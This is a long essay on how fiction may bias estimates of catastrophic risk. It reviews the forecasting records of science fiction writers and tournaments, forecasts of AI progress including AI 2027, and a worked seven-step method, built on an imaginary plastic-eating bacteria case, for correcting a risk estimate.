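Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things use only one form of each. Proteins, for instance, consist of left-handed building blocks. Biologists have considered making a "mirror" bacterium, in which every such molecule is reversed. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal Science that nobody should create one without strong evidence that it would be safe. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off their usual defenses. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away.

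The danger from mirror bacteria resembles Drexler's original warning more than anything in *Jurassic Park*. He described artificial "bacteria" that would outcompete real ones and spread on the wind. Both dangers involve something that copies itself, has no natural enemies and could damage life across the planet. Drexler's scenario was turned into a thriller and came to be treated as a joke, but most people couldn't name a film about mirror bacteria.

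Scientists took the second warning more seriously from the start. Some of its signatories, including Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. This is what we would expect if fame in fiction makes experts dismissive, but the second warning also had better evidence behind it. Bacteria already copy themselves, and chemists have made mirror-image versions of several proteins, while no one has shown that an assembler can work. An expert who had never heard of *Prey* could reasonably give mirror bacteria the higher probability.

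The case shows that a danger can alarm specialists even if it sounds strange and no famous film has depicted it. It is much weaker evidence about the public. Bostrom's good-story bias implies that people will underrate a danger they have never seen on screen, but most people have probably not heard of this one, and a person who has never considered a risk has no estimate to distort. Those who do hear of a germ that the body can't recognize may well think of an old story like *The Andromeda Strain*.

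## How accurate science fiction and forecasters have been

Someone who hears about mirror bacteria may think of *The Andromeda Strain*. The resemblance is evidence about the danger only if authors are more likely to write about events that will happen than about events that won't. Nobody has measured whether this is true of plots, but researchers have scored the predictions that three famous science fiction writers made outside their stories.

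### What three novelists predicted in earnest

In 2022, Arb Research scored hundreds of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked for the review and describes it in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right about it, so he looked up a phrase he remembered, "the Big Three of science fiction", and used those names. Choosing them this way meant he didn't deliberately pick lucky forecasters, but a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous might never have joined the Big Three.

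The Arb team collected 475 files, covering about a third of the writers' non-fiction. They marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or in a third category for ambiguous predictions and near misses, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no existing trend pointed to it). Most predictions had no date, so the team usually gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

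| Author | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Share correct, leaving out the ambiguous group | Share correct, counting that group as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that they would have conquered it. Of the predictions rated difficult (4 or 5), Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24, and Heinlein 1 of 17.

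Karnofsky thinks these records look "fine" for people who were mostly guessing. He has a stake in the question because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and critics had told him that long-range forecasts are worthless.

The programmer Dan Luu is much harsher. He scored people on Wikipedia's list of futurists, and none of those with enough clear predictions to score got more than 10% right. He objects that Karnofsky left near misses out of the percentages instead of counting them as wrong. The table's last column counts both near misses and ambiguous predictions as wrong. Luu would count only the near misses, so his method would give figures between the last two columns. He also objects that Arb's scorers gave credit for predictions too vague to turn out false, including a statement that something "may well" happen and a string of questions about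 whether computers would spoil professional sports. Even so, Luu accepts that the three novelists would score well above his futurists if their near misses were counted as wrong.

Strict scoring also loses information. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply on LessWrong, points out that if someone in 1960 forecasts an unlikely event for 2010, they are wrong in a very different way if it happens in 2011 than if it never happens. The reply also reanalyzes a group's ratings of 105 predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made about 2019. Between 3 and 14 of them count as true, depending on whether the scoring uses the raters' mean, median or most common mark.

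Even an undisputed hit rate would not show how much evidence a prediction provides. Suppose that 20% of comparable claims about the future come true, whoever makes them. If 44% of Asimov's come true, then learning that he predicted something should raise its probability from 20% to 44%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 3. But if 44% of comparable claims come true anyway, the ratio is 1 and his prediction provides no evidence. The difficulty ratings were meant to address this, but the scorers already knew the outcomes, and a prediction that came true can look obvious afterward.

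A story's plot is probably weaker evidence about the future than its author's non-fiction. Asimov correctly forecast that nobody would have gone to Mars, but that would be a poor plot for a novel. In an essay he could also say that something was unlikely or decades away, while a story has to show it happening. Asimov denied having a gift for prediction. His story "Everest", in which no climber would ever conquer the mountain, appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top, according to the magazine Big Issue.

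The best predictors Luu found included Microsoft executives in the 1990s, who knew their industry in detail and examined their own mistakes. None were novelists or professional futurists. Luu picked them from memory, so he may have remembered the successes and forgotten equally knowledgeable people who were wrong. But if he is right, readers can better judge a thriller's picture of real laboratories by asking how much its author knows about them.

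### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Novelists' records show how far to trust people who imagine dramatic futures, but forecasters can also dismiss such futures too readily. The largest test of this is a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had proven records of accuracy on short-term questions, and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They forecast and debated in four stages. They earned rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others forecast better.

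The median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. A superforecaster would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about eight to move from the lower figure (odds of about 1 to 262) to the higher one (about 1 to 32). Months of debate barely narrowed the gap, so the superforecasters evidently did not think the experts had supplied such evidence.

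Neither the experts nor the superforecasters are obvious authorities on the question. People who already fear a technology may be more likely to become experts on its dangers, which would raise the experts' median. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years, often in politics, where assuming that little will change is usually a good start. Samotsvety, another forecasting group with a strong record, gave much higher estimates of AI risk than the superforecasters, according to a discussion under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. One commenter there guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and knew more about the technology.

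The Forecasting Research Institute could not check the forecasts of extinction, but 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, experts had assigned a 24.6% probability to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters 9.7%. Those probabilities have logarithmic scores of −1.40 and −2.33, both worse than the −0.69 for a forecast of 50%. These figures cover only a handful of questions, several of them about similar tests of AI ability, so one wrong assumption about the speed of progress could have made many forecasts wrong at once.

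The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so their underestimate of AI progress came from something particular to AI rather than a general doubt about new technology. The absurdity heuristic is one possible explanation, but they may also have known too little about AI or assumed that a recent burst of progress would fade.

### Forecasts of AI progress since then

The pattern continued after the tournament. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

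The largest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although the result still awaits formal validation. He also reports that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had forecast a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous problem by the end of 2027, which scores −2.66 if the September result holds up.

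Todd's conclusion depends partly on which forecasts one counts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey in which forecasters predicted AI scores on several benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, for the end of 2025. The median forecasts were mostly close to the actual scores.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
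| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% | Epoch AI |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Todd's own forecast |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 | Todd's own forecast |

The errors in the table run in one direction, though the one for FrontierMath in 2025 is negligible. Errors in the other direction are easy to find among the boldest predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public claims about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of them, and four had failed, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses loud claims, which tend to be extreme, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters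 in general. Still, a person could have gone wrong by believing every dramatic prediction as well as by ignoring them all.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, neither related to films. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. He also misread how scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, an equivalent rise would take a score of 10% to 20%, but someone who thinks in percentage points will expect 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

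### *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) combines forecasting with storytelling. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material in a more engaging style. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over AI research and then surpass humans. To prepare, the team ran about 25 role-playing exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again.

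This method addresses some of Yudkowsky's objections to fiction as evidence. The scenario's stated goal is accuracy, it includes numbers and dates that readers can check, and it is presented as one of many possible futures. It also has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. But offering two endings doesn't show how likely either is, and because each added detail makes a scenario less probable, events were always very unlikely to follow either version closely.

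AI 2027 attaches probabilities to particular milestones instead of to the plot. The year in the title was the mode, the single year in which human-level AI was thought most likely to arrive. The medians, the dates by which the chance was thought to reach 50%, were somewhat later. The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to arrival before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to later or never. Her mode is 2027, but her median is 2029, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that human-level AI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

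A story can't easily convey this, because its events have to happen in a particular year. In November 2025 the authors added a note to prevent misunderstandings, and in January 2026 they publicly corrected press reports, saying they had never been confident in the 2027 date. Readers seem to have treated the most detailed scenario as the whole forecast, as we would expect from the argument about fictional evidence. But journalists make similar mistakes with forecasts that contain no story.

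The team could grade the scenario because it contains many checkable claims. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of the story took about 18 months. By July 2026 they had raised the figure to about 75%. Todd puts the pace at 70–90% of that predicted and ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts he examined. The scenario was too cautious in at least one respect. Its largest AI company is earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

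The forecasts have changed repeatedly since publication. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A much larger change came in November, after METR, which measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI itself accounted for most of the increase.

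In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4% under even the team's most aggressive model. All of them now expect that AI will probably become able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

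They reached these figures by extending several trends and adjusting their model to fit METR's estimate. Most of the methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028, but they share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR also would not have been surprised by a true speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Still, anyone can check these calculations without reading the story.

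A search found no detailed critique that rejected *AI 2027* for being science fiction, though one may exist. A critic could fairly say that its vivid narrative makes an unlikely sequence of events feel likely. That would be a reason to doubt the sequence, but not the dates, which depend on trends. The closest example of such a dismissal that Todd mentions is from July 2025, when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon succeed in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Schmidt turned out to be right. But "fantasy" is an ordinary word for something a person thinks won't happen, so the remark doesn't show that a resemblance to fiction influenced Marcus.

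### From faster progress to greater danger

People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its dangers. The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly

chance that very powerful AI arrives by then × chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does

Two forecasters could both put the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.4% for different reasons. The first thinks powerful AI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The second thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving but only a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. If both become certain that it will arrive in 2027, the first should raise her total to 4% and the second only to 0.5%. The tournament's medians for extinction don't show how many superforecasters resembled each.

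An early arrival could also make catastrophe more likely by leaving less time to prepare. Lifland and colleagues believe it would, and they call for a pause because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe. That conclusion depends on evidence about safety methods, which accurate forecasts of benchmark scores can't provide.

Showing that resemblance to fiction caused anyone's errors is harder still. Forecasters' arguments against extinction included the difficulty of reaching millions of people in remote places and the lack of any incentive for an AI to go to the trouble of killing them. A person could make these arguments without having heard of *Terminator*. A search for reasons from the tournament that mention science fiction found none, but participants may have avoided writing down a reason that would not persuade anyone.

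Forecasters underestimated scores on mathematics and programming tests, which no famous film depicts. Resemblance to fiction can't easily explain those errors, and whatever caused them could also have lowered estimates on more dramatic questions. To find a separate effect of fiction, researchers would need to show that forecasters were further off on film-like questions than on dull ones about equally rapid progress.

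## How to correct an estimate for the influence of fiction

Nobody knows how much films contributed to forecasters' errors, but someone who suspects that a film has affected her estimate can still check it in seven steps. Research on judgment and forecasting gives each step some support, but the studies dealt with subjects such as politics and baseball, and none directly tested whether a step removes the influence of fiction.

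Suppose a company has begun treating landfills with bacteria engineered to digest plastic, and in a popular film, similar bacteria escape and dissolve a city. An analyst wants to know how likely a real disaster is. The company, the film and all the numbers in this example are imaginary.

### 1. State the outcome, the date and the test

The analyst asks whether, by the end of 2040, the bacteria will cause at least $1 billion of damage in a single year to plastic still in use, according to the national insurance regulator. She doesn't ask "Could it happen like in the film?" because people would disagree about what counts as "like the film", so nobody could settle the question.

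Leaving out the film keeps it from determining which question journalists ask. To take an example from Read the Sequences, they could ask how anyone knows that connecting a brain to a computer makes people less kind, instead of asking whether the future will contain *Star Trek*'s Borg.

A precise test also makes it harder to excuse a failed prediction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that experts whose predictions failed often said they had nearly been right, but almost none of them excused other people's failed predictions in this way.

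### 2. List the causal steps and drop the plot details

In the film, the bacteria escape during a storm, a corrupt executive hides the leak, and an airliner breaks up in flight. The analyst asks whether each detail is necessary for $1 billion of damage. None is, so she drops them all. Each extra detail would make the story less probable, even if it made it more convincing.

Three steps remain. The bacteria must survive outside the landfills, which she thinks is 25% likely. If they do, there is a 15% chance that they will digest plastic in use fast enough to damage it. If that happens, there is a 40% chance that the damage will reach $1 billion in a year before anyone stops it. The chance of all three is

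0.25 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.015, or 1.5%

She then looks for routes the film left out, such as the bacteria passing the gene for digesting plastic to hardier bacteria in the soil. She gives all the other routes together a 0.5% chance, which brings her total to 2%. This search matters because people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen.

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) list several promising methods, including dividing a problem into parts. They taught some forecasters to use decision trees, which map the ways events could unfold, but didn't test this technique separately from the rest of the training.

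### 3. Set a base rate from more than one reference class

The analyst now estimates the risk by counting past cases. She finds that 1 in 200 microbial products released into the environment caused damage on this scale, a base rate of 0.5%. Among species introduced to control pests, the base rate was 8%. Microbial products are biologically more similar to the bacteria, but introduced species show what can happen when something that reproduces reaches a new place.

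She has no strong reason to prefer either class, so she takes 2%, which is four times the lower rate and a quarter of the higher one. This matches her estimate from the causal steps only because the numbers were made up for this example. With a real risk, the two methods would often disagree, and she should be more uncertain the further apart their estimates are.

Tetlock's results support starting with base rates. His experts did barely better than someone who gave every possible answer the same probability, and simple rules that extended the recent past into the future beat them. Collins concludes that political observers who know the base rates should predict the most common outcome. For a rare disaster, this would mean always predicting that nothing will happen. To avoid that, the analyst keeps the 2% instead of rounding it down to zero.

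### 4. Count the film once, as a likelihood ratio

The film's existence is a piece of evidence, though usually a weak one. To find out how weak, the analyst asks how likely such a film would be if the bacteria were going to cause the damage, and how likely it would be if they weren't. Screenwriters sometimes talk to biologists, so they are a little more likely to hear about a real danger. But a dissolving city makes a good plot either way. She answers 90% and 75%, which gives a likelihood ratio of

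0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2

Her 2% is odds of 1 to 49. Multiplying by 1.2 gives odds of 1.2 to 49, or a probability of 2.4%.

Suppose the film had left her feeling that the danger was about 15% likely. To justify that estimate, she would need a likelihood ratio of about 8.6. If studios were 90% likely to make the film when the danger was real, they would have to be only about 10% likely to make it when it wasn't. If the film had instead made the danger seem silly and she had lowered her estimate to 0.1%, she would need a ratio of about 1 to 20, which would require studios to avoid real dangers almost entirely. Neither is a believable account of how studios choose plots, so a film like this seldom justifies either change. An exception might be a film whose writer had worked for the company and seen unpublished test results.

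The 90% and 75% are guesses, but the result isn't very sensitive to them. A ratio of 2 would raise her estimate from 2% to 3.9%, and a ratio of 0.8 would lower it to 1.6%.

Counting the film more than once causes a much larger error. The analyst may also see the poster, a sequel, a parody and many jokes. If she treated 20 such encounters as separate pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, her estimate would rise from 2% to 44%. These encounters happen only because the film exists, so they add no further evidence. The film itself adds none if its writer took the idea from a scientific article that the analyst has already taken into account.

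Collins reports that few of Tetlock's experts spontaneously considered how likely an event would be if their own view of the world were wrong, which is the step that produces the 75% in this calculation. The experts also changed their beliefs too little when events surprised them. Those Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas, made about 59% of the change that Bayes' rule required, while "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, made 19%.

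### 5. Reword the risk in unfamiliar terms

The analyst rewords the description of the danger to remove the film's images. "Plastic-eating bacteria get loose" becomes "a microbial waste treatment spreads beyond its sites and degrades polymer parts in pipes and cables". She then estimates the probability again, or asks a colleague who hasn't heard her answer. If the familiar wording produces 6% and the unfamiliar wording 2%, the film has probably inflated the estimate. If the familiar wording produces 0.1% instead, the film has probably deflated it, and an estimate that close to zero would have serious consequences for her if it were wrong.

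According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Yudkowsky cites a related experiment in which groups of business students about to travel to Bangkok were each offered one type of terrorism insurance. On average, they would pay $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover the flights in both directions, and $7.44 to cover the entire trip. The students offered the most coverage were therefore willing to pay the least. They named prices rather than probabilities, but the wording evidently affected how they thought about the risk.

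If the two descriptions lead to different answers, the wording matters, but the difference doesn't show which answer is right. Technical language can make a serious danger sound routine, so both descriptions must contain the same facts. Matching answers don't prove that the film had no influence, because the analyst may still recognize its plot in the reworded description. Many people's answers may also stay the same, as happened when Young and Carpenter replaced "autonomous weapons" with "killer robots".

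### 6. List rival outcomes and make them add up to 100%

Imagining one outcome can make it seem more likely, as it did for Carroll's students before the 1976 election. Koehler argues in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) that people who imagine or explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and neglect the alternatives while checking how well it accounts for the evidence. Someone watching a film may do something similar, since following the plot means temporarily accepting its premise, such as that bacteria can dissolve a city.

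Considering another outcome can remove the effect. In early summer 1993, Hirt and Markman gave 115 baseball fans detailed reports on the seven teams in one division (*Multiple Explanation*, 1995). Some fans imagined that the Montreal Expos had won the division and wrote down possible reasons. Others did the same and then explained a win by a different team. Everyone estimated the chance that the Expos would win.

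| Wins that participants explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Expos | 68.6% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45.3% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51.4% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45.1% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64.5% |

Explaining an Expos win added about 23 percentage points, and explaining a win by a plausible rival removed most or all of the increase. Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to win, made little difference. Participants who explained a win by the Cardinals or the Cubs also gave a higher rank to the eventual division winners, the Philadelphia Phillies, although nobody had asked for an explanation of a Phillies win. Thinking of one plausible alternative seems to have led them to think of others.

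Even the lower estimates were probably too high. Participants who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, yet on average they ranked the Phillies slightly above the Expos. If they had also given the Phillies 46%, only 8% would have remained for the other five teams, including four they considered fairly strong.

Tetlock saw this error on a larger scale when he tested a method popular with business consultants, who try to reduce clients' overconfidence by asking them to imagine many detailed futures. He had experts work through scenarios for the breakup of Canada and for Japan's economy. The Canadian scenarios combined election results, referendums on Quebec's independence, economic downturns and levels of hostility. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterward, their probabilities for Canada added up to 158% on average,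 and the foxes' added up to 209%.

The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate. Econlib (2006) reports that experts raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, and that foxes who specialized in the subject were the most affected. According to Collins, even with the probabilities scaled back down to total 100%, the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs, whom they had previously beaten.

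Hedgehogs resisted the exercise because they dismissed the odd scenarios. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2017) found that experts with strong theoretical commitments were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly turned out differently. An expert like this might be hard to mislead with a film but also hard to persuade with good evidence.

The baseball experiment and Tetlock's exercises seem to support opposite advice about imagining alternatives, perhaps because the baseball fans explained one rival outcome, while Tetlock's experts worked through many detailed paths and lost track of the total. The analyst should therefore list a few plausible rivals and divide 100% among them instead of judging each one separately.

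| Outcome by the end of 2040 | Judged one at a time | Scaled down to 100% | Judged together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1 billion of damage in a year | 15% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Less damage than that | 25% | 16.1% | 3% |
| Bacteria spread but cause no damage | 40% | 25.8% | 21% |
| Bacteria don't spread | 75% | 48.4% | 73.6% |
| Total | 155% | 100% | 100% |

Scaling down lowers the estimate for the worst outcome to 9.7%, still about four times the 2.4% she reached from the evidence. Scaling shrinks every number by the same proportion, but the film had exaggerated some more than others.

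### 7. Record the estimate and score it

The analyst writes down the 2.4%, the date and her reasons, because without a record she may later misremember what she thought. Collins reports that many of Tetlock's experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they had.

Trying to be fair afterward does not replace a record made beforehand. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real legal case, about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge for blockages that could cause a flood. Only 24% of participants who knew just what the city had known at the time thought it should have taken precautions. Among those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent. A third group was explicitly told to avoid hindsight, and 56% of them still called the city negligent.

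The logarithmic score shows what the analyst would gain or lose with each of the three estimates.

| Estimate | Score if the damage happens | Score if it doesn't | Average if 2.4% of such dangers come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −1.90 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| 2.4% | −3.73 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 | −0.001 | −0.17 |

Estimates like 2.4% will look best only when accuracy is averaged over many similar questions. On this question alone, a more extreme estimate will look better, either the high one of 15% if the damage happens or the low one of 0.1% if it doesn't.

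She also can't wait until 2040 to learn whether her method works. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that Tetlock's experts became less accurate as the events they forecast became more distant. A few of his smaller exercises covered 50 or 100 years, and nobody can score some of those forecasts until 2097. The analyst can instead score her forecasts of the early causal steps, such as whether inspectors will find the bacteria outside a treated landfill by the end of 2028. If these forecasts prove accurate, they would support her judgment about the bacteria's spread, but they would be weaker evidence for her estimate of the final damage.

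### How much training improves forecasts

The best evidence that people can learn such methods comes from a two-year forecasting tournament that Mellers and colleagues entered. Their forecasters answered 199 questions about world politics, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to about 45 minutes of training in probability, to training in building scenarios, or to no training. The probability training taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence.

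Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. In the first year, people who worked alone scored 0.44 without training and 0.40 with probability training on forecasts made in the first week of a question, an improvement of about 9%. On a yes-or-no question, those scores correspond to giving the correct answer a probability of about 53% and 55%.

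The benefit of training is modest, but it lasted through a season of forecasting after less than an hour of instruction. In the second year, however, untrained teams scored slightly better than trained teams in the first week of a question (0.38 versus 0.40, where lower is better), although trained teams did better in the middle of the period.

Scenario training helped too, though less than probability training. The trainers warned people not to give rival outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, which may explain why the result differs from Tetlock's.

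Later results were similar. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a study of four years of tournaments by Chang and colleagues (2016), which found that less than an hour of training each year improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Collins says there is limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions, and calls this program a rare exception.

Another exception was a training game rather than a lesson. Sellier and colleagues (2019) found that people who had played it made better decisions in a later business case, apparently because they were less inclined to look only for evidence that confirmed their first idea. The game gave players practice and personal feedback as well as warnings about bias, which may explain why it worked when simply warning readers about errors in stories did not.

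These trials tested packages of advice, so they can't show how much any one step contributes. The tournament's forecasters were volunteers with university degrees, and their questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Nobody asked them about a danger they knew from a film. The training might help more with estimates influenced by fiction, which may need larger corrections, or it might not help at all.

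### How the method can go wrong

Someone who has learned that films inflate estimates may lower her own whenever she remembers a film. If the analyst's 2% came entirely from causal steps and past cases, fiction didn't inflate it, and halving it would make it too low. Most surveys after *The Day After* found no rise in the perceived likelihood of nuclear war, so lowering every viewer's estimate by a standard amount would have made many of them less accurate. The analyst should correct only for an influence she can detect, for example from a gap between her answers to the two wordings.

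Choosing a convenient reference class can undo the benefit of using base rates. An analyst could cite microbial products and report 0.5% to reassure people, or cite introduced species and report 8% to alarm them, and either estimate would appear to rely on history. Naming the classes before counting the cases, and then reporting every result, makes this kind of selection harder.

A reference class that contains only small disasters can also mislead an honest analyst. Yudkowsky cites research suggesting that managers on flood plains treated the floods they had recently experienced as an upper limit on the losses worth worrying about. If no microbial product has caused more than $50 million of damage, that is some evidence against a $1 billion disaster, but it doesn't rule one out.

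The remark "it is only a film" is a good reason not to raise an estimate because of the film, but it doesn't justify dismissing other evidence. Suppose a laboratory finds that the bacteria weaken ordinary water pipes within a month, and that this result is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. The analyst should then raise her estimate from 2.4% to about 20%, which is higher than the 15% that the film couldn't justify. If a colleague replies that this sounds just like the film, she still has no reason to ignore the laboratory's result. She also shouldn't raise her estimate because people laugh at the danger, since they would probably laugh whether or not it was real.

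### Finding possibilities and studying reactions

The analyst can still use fiction to look for ways the damage could happen. A novelist might have thought of the gene passing to soil bacteria before she did. She can add that route to her list and look for evidence about it, as she would if a colleague had suggested it.

Researchers can also use experiments to study some of the questions that stories raise about how people would behave around a new technology. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes doing this systematically by simulating a technology that doesn't exist yet, randomly assigning participants to different versions of it, and measuring what they think and do.

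In the Moral Machine experiment, people around the world made more than 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Other researchers have tested whether people obey a robot boss by secretly controlling the robot's decisions.

Such experiments could improve some parts of a risk estimate. The analyst's 25% estimate for the bacteria surviving outside the landfills depends partly on whether workers disinfect their trucks. Researchers could build a mock treatment site and count how often busy people skip this step. The results would help her estimate how many bacteria leave the site, but not whether they could survive in soil.

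However, Rahwan and colleagues warn that when a description leaves gaps, some participants will fill them with science fiction they already know. An experiment on reactions to a new robot could partly measure reactions to *Terminator*. More detailed descriptions, virtual reality and working models of apps leave fewer gaps, but they can also impose the experimenter's own idea of the future. The real technology may also turn out differently. For example, early surveys measured how people felt about using nanotechnology to improve their mental abilities, but the field didn't develop in that direction.

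For these reasons, Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that exist at least as a small prototype, and effects that are moderate and appear quickly. They suggest studying narrower uses of AI, such as self-driving cars or medical triage, because experiments on its most sweeping effects are hard to design. The method is therefore least suited to unprecedented catastrophes, for which people have little to rely on except fiction.
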